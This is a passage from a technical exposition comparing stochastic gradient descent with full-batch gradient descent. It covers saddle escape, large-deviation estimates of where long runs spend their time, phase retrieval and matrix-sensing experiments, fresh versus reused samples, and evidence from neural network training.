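| Original measurements | (0, −2.12) | (0, 0) | (0, 2.12) |
| First two mixed | (−1.84, −1.06) | (1.84, −1.06) | (0, 2.12) |

With the original measurements, SGD started at the bad point never leaves the line x₁ = 0, as described earlier. With the mixed measurements, two of the three possible first steps take it off the line. If we treat the motion along x₁ as a random walk with the cubic drift calculated earlier, the average escape time is about 12,000 steps at step size 0.001. At the truth, all the gradients are zero in both versions. So the same loss can trap SGD permanently or not at all, depending on how the measurements are written.

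That bad point is a degenerate saddle, so the noise only has to start the iterate moving. Escaping a true local minimum would be much harder, because the noise would have to carry the iterate uphill.

### Where a long run spends its time

Large-deviation theory estimates the probability of such climbs. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) assigns every path an action, which is zero if the path follows gradient flow and grows with the noise needed to push the iterate off it. If B is the smallest action of any path from one group of critical points to another, SGD makes that transition with probability about e^(−B/η). Combining these smallest actions gives each group an energy E, and in the long run the share of time SGD spends near a group is proportional to e^(−E/η).

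If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² everywhere, the energy is 2f/σ², so SGD spends most of its time near the global minimum. If the noise varies from place to place, the region SGD visits most can be elsewhere. In both cases, SGD spends more time near some minimum than near any saddle or maximum.

Waiting times are very sensitive to the step size η because they depend on it through the factor e^(B/η). In the 2 × 2 loss with κ = 4, the bad point is a true but shallow minimum. If the measurements are mixed so that the noise has a component along x₁, a rough calculation gives B ≈ 0.05. The factor is then about 150 for η = 0.01 but more than 10²¹ for η = 0.001.

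Noise that shrinks with the loss changes the cost of climbing out. Azizian and colleagues discuss this case because earlier experiments on deep networks found noise variance roughly proportional to the loss. In one dimension, if the variance is v·f(x), the cost of climbing from a minimum to a barrier is

(2/v) ln(f at the barrier / f at the minimum).

For an exact fit the denominator is zero, so the logarithm is infinite and SGD never leaves. For the bad minimum at κ = 4 the logarithm is 0.04. At κ = 100, where the wrong answer fits nearly as well as the truth, it is 2.6, about 60 times larger. SGD therefore favours the truth least when the measurements are badly conditioned, because the residuals at a bad minimum are then small and produce little noise to help it escape.

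This last step is an extrapolation. The main theorems of Azizian and colleagues assume noise in every direction at every point, and exact recovery violates that assumption at the truth, at X = 0 and along lines such as x₁ = 0. The theorems also describe long-run behaviour, which may take impractically long to appear. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) uses the same theory to study how long SGD takes.

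### Phase retrieval with half the data at each step

Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021), in *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, compared SGD with full-batch descent directly. They used the quartic phase-retrieval loss with 1,000 unknowns and three Gaussian measurements per unknown, and kept the iterates on a sphere. Every run started with an overlap of 0.2 with the signal, compared with about 0.03 for a random start. They ran each method 500 times for 100,000 steps at step size 0.01, and counted a run as successful if its loss fell below 10⁻⁷.

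| Method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 9% |
| SGD with a fresh random half of the data at each step | 30% |
| Persistent SGD, also with half the data | 99% |

In persistent SGD, each measurement stays in the batch, or out of it, for about 100 steps on average. The run therefore descends for a while on the loss of nearly the same half of the data. A bad minimum of the full loss is usually not a minimum of the loss on that half, but the true solution fits any subset. With a fresh batch at every step, much of the noise averages out before the iterate has moved far.

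The differences are far too large to be chance, and they are good evidence that noise can make runs succeed that would otherwise fail. However, most of the gain comes from a modified algorithm, a persistent version of SGD. The noise of ordinary SGD vanishes as the step size goes to zero, and the method becomes gradient flow. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) introduces the persistent version for this reason, since its noise remains in the limit.

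Recovery was best at intermediate batch sizes and intermediate persistence times. Langevin dynamics, which adds white noise of a fixed strength to the full gradient, also worked best at an intermediate temperature. Mignacco and colleagues had to switch its noise off near the end, whereas SGD's noise shrinks on its own as the fit improves.

Other experiments used random starts, with 2.5 measurements per unknown and up to 2,500 unknowns. The median run of persistent SGD recovered the signal, while the median full-batch run stayed on a plateau. Full-batch descent needs about six measurements per unknown at comparable sizes.

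### The same comparison for Gaussian matrix measurements

Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent outperforms Gradient Descent in recovering a high-dimensional signal*, studied a model even closer to the original question. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the products wᵢwⱼ with Gaussian weights. Apart from the missing diagonal, this is rank-one matrix sensing with dense Gaussian matrices. They solved equations that describe SGD exactly in the limit of infinitely many unknowns, using step size 0.1 and a starting overlap of 10⁻⁴. In that limit, the result can't come from the finite-size effects that help full-batch descent in small phase-retrieval problems.

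For each batch size, they recorded how long recovery took as the number of measurements fell, and fitted a power law to estimate the number at which this time becomes infinite.

| Share of data per step | Measurements per unknown at the fitted threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.28 |
| 20% | 2.26 |
| 10% | 1.84 |

Using a tenth of the data at each step lowers the threshold by 19%, while using a fifth makes almost no difference. The thresholds are extrapolations without error bars, so those for full-batch descent and for SGD with a fifth of the data are best read as equal. But SGD with the smallest batch still recovered the signal in finite time at 2.28, the fitted threshold for full-batch descent.

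For rank one, the best possible guarantee based on RIP needs about 14 measurements per unknown, while full-batch descent works from about 2.28. Sampling noise lowers that threshold to 1.84. Most of the gap between the landscape theorem and practice therefore has nothing to do with SGD, at least for Gaussian measurements.

Close to its threshold, SGD first settles into a state with little or no overlap with the signal, and that state later becomes unstable. Full-batch descent behaves similarly, but it keeps slowing down during the first stage, while SGD fluctuates steadily. Kamali and Urbani leave open what determines the threshold for SGD.

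### Fresh samples against reused samples

Many theorems about SGD concern a different algorithm, one-pass or online SGD, which uses each sample only once. Comparing it with full-batch descent changes both the noise and the reuse of data.

Reusing samples can matter more than sampling noise. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, study phase retrieval with d unknowns and a quadratic function capped so that no single measurement can dominate. From a random start, full-batch gradient flow reaches a definite overlap with the signal using on the order of d samples, while one-pass SGD with stable step sizes needs on the order of d log d. Escaping the tiny initial overlap takes time proportional to log d, and one-pass SGD needs new samples throughout, while full-batch descent can reuse the same samples.

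Without the cap, the advantage disappears, because gradient flow that maximises the correlation between predictions and data amounts to power iteration on the matrix (2/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is the i-th measurement vector and n the number of samples. With far fewer than d log d samples, the few largest yᵢ determine this matrix's leading eigenvector, which has almost no overlap with the signal. Even with the cap, the separation is modest, since log d is only about 14 for a million unknowns, and it comes from reusing data, not from the absence of noise. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) likewise finds that, with a number of samples linear in the dimension, SGD that reuses its data can learn some targets that one-pass SGD cannot learn with that many.

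Results on spiked tensors appear to favour SGD. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in High Dimensions for Multi-Spiked Tensor PCA* (Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo, 2024) proves that one-pass SGD can recover several vectors hidden in noisy tensors with p indices. It recovers all of them, in some order, from slightly more than N^(p−2) samples, where N is the number of entries in each vector. The guarantee for gradient flow in the companion paper, *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo, 2024), requires N^(p−1) samples to recover more than the first vector. With p = 3 and N = 1,000, the guarantees require about a thousand samples for SGD and a million for gradient flow.

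But the gap between the two numbers probably comes from the proof technique. Both numbers are sufficient conditions, and neither paper proves that gradient flow fails with fewer samples. Fresh samples make the noise independent from step to step, which makes it much easier to control in a proof. For the first vector, where the gradient-flow proof can still control the noise, the sample counts for the two methods grow as the same power of N. In a simulation with p = 3, N = 1,000 and 1,000 samples, Ben Arous and colleagues saw gradient flow recover all three hidden vectors.

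*Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (2025) studies phase retrieval with unevenly scaled inputs. In that setting, one-pass SGD in 300 dimensions went through the same phases as gradient flow, but less smoothly.

### Noise that leads to a worse point

With large steps, sampling noise can hold SGD at a saddle (see the section on saddle points). Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) give an extreme case in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. Each SGD step uses either w²/2 or −w² as the loss, with equal probability, so the average loss is −w²/4, which has a maximum at zero. Full-batch descent with step size 1 multiplies w by 1.5 at every step and escapes. SGD with the same step size either sets w to zero, where it stays, or triples it. It therefore converges to the maximum with probability one.

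The example also shows that the intuition behind smoothing, which is based on the average step, can lead us to expect escape where typical runs are trapped. Almost every run is at zero, but the average of w grows like 1.5ᵗ because a vanishing fraction of runs become enormous. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming bounded noise and small steps.

A second example is a tiny network computing w₂(w₁x)² for the single input x = 1, with labels −1 and 2 equally likely. No weights fit both labels. At the global minima the prediction is 0.5, the loss is 2.25, and the gradients for the two labels point in opposite directions, so the noise is strong. At the saddle (0, 0) the loss is 2.5 and both gradients are zero. With step size 0.001 the runs reached the global minima, but with step size 0.1 all 1,000 runs ended at the saddle.

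SGD tends to stay where its noise vanishes. This helps in exact matrix recovery, where the noise vanishes at the true matrix M*, but here the noise is in the wrong place. Measurement errors weaken the advantage in recovery too, because they leave nonzero residuals, and therefore noise, at M*, while the noise at X = 0 remains exactly zero.

### Evidence from neural networks

Kleinberg and colleagues tested their condition on two image classifiers, a ResNet and a DenseNet with about a million parameters each. They trained both on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets for 300 epochs (passes through the data). From the fifth epoch on, the negative gradient pointed partly towards the network's final weights almost every time they checked, except early in the DenseNet's training on CIFAR-10. This was also true at random points within distance 0.5 of the path the weights took.

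Using the end of a run as its own target is somewhat circular, so Kleinberg and colleagues also trained 50 copies of a smaller ResNet that shared only their first 10 epochs. They checked whether the downhill direction at points on each path led toward the end points of all the paths, and it did in all but two of 343,000 checks. This suggests that the paths shared a broad slope. But the gradients pointed the right way before any smoothing, so the measurements don't show that noise carries SGD out of a minimum. A third architecture, VGG, did not show the pattern.

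Safran and Shamir, in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018), studied much smaller networks, whose output is a sum of ReLU units (each returns its input if positive and zero otherwise). The inputs are Gaussian, and a network of the same size with perpendicular weight vectors generates the targets, so a perfect fit exists. They proved with computer assistance that the loss has spurious local minima for networks of 6 to 20 units. Gradient descent from random starts often ended in one, especially in larger networks. These failures became rare when the trained network had one or two more units than the target network.

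This closely parallels adding extra columns in matrix recovery, since a change in the loss turned failure into success. The experiments used the exact expected loss, which has no sampling noise, so they don't show whether SGD would have escaped.

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2022), Geiping and colleagues trained large modern networks to classify CIFAR-10 images using full-batch gradients, which have no sampling noise, and reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. This took careful tuning and an explicit penalty to replace a bias that SGD has on its own, so the noise had been useful but could be replaced. Test accuracy also doesn't measure whether a method finds a global minimum. Networks of this size can fit their training images almost perfectly with either method, so the comparison is about which of many good fits a method selects, while the phase-retrieval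 experiments test whether it finds the only good fit.
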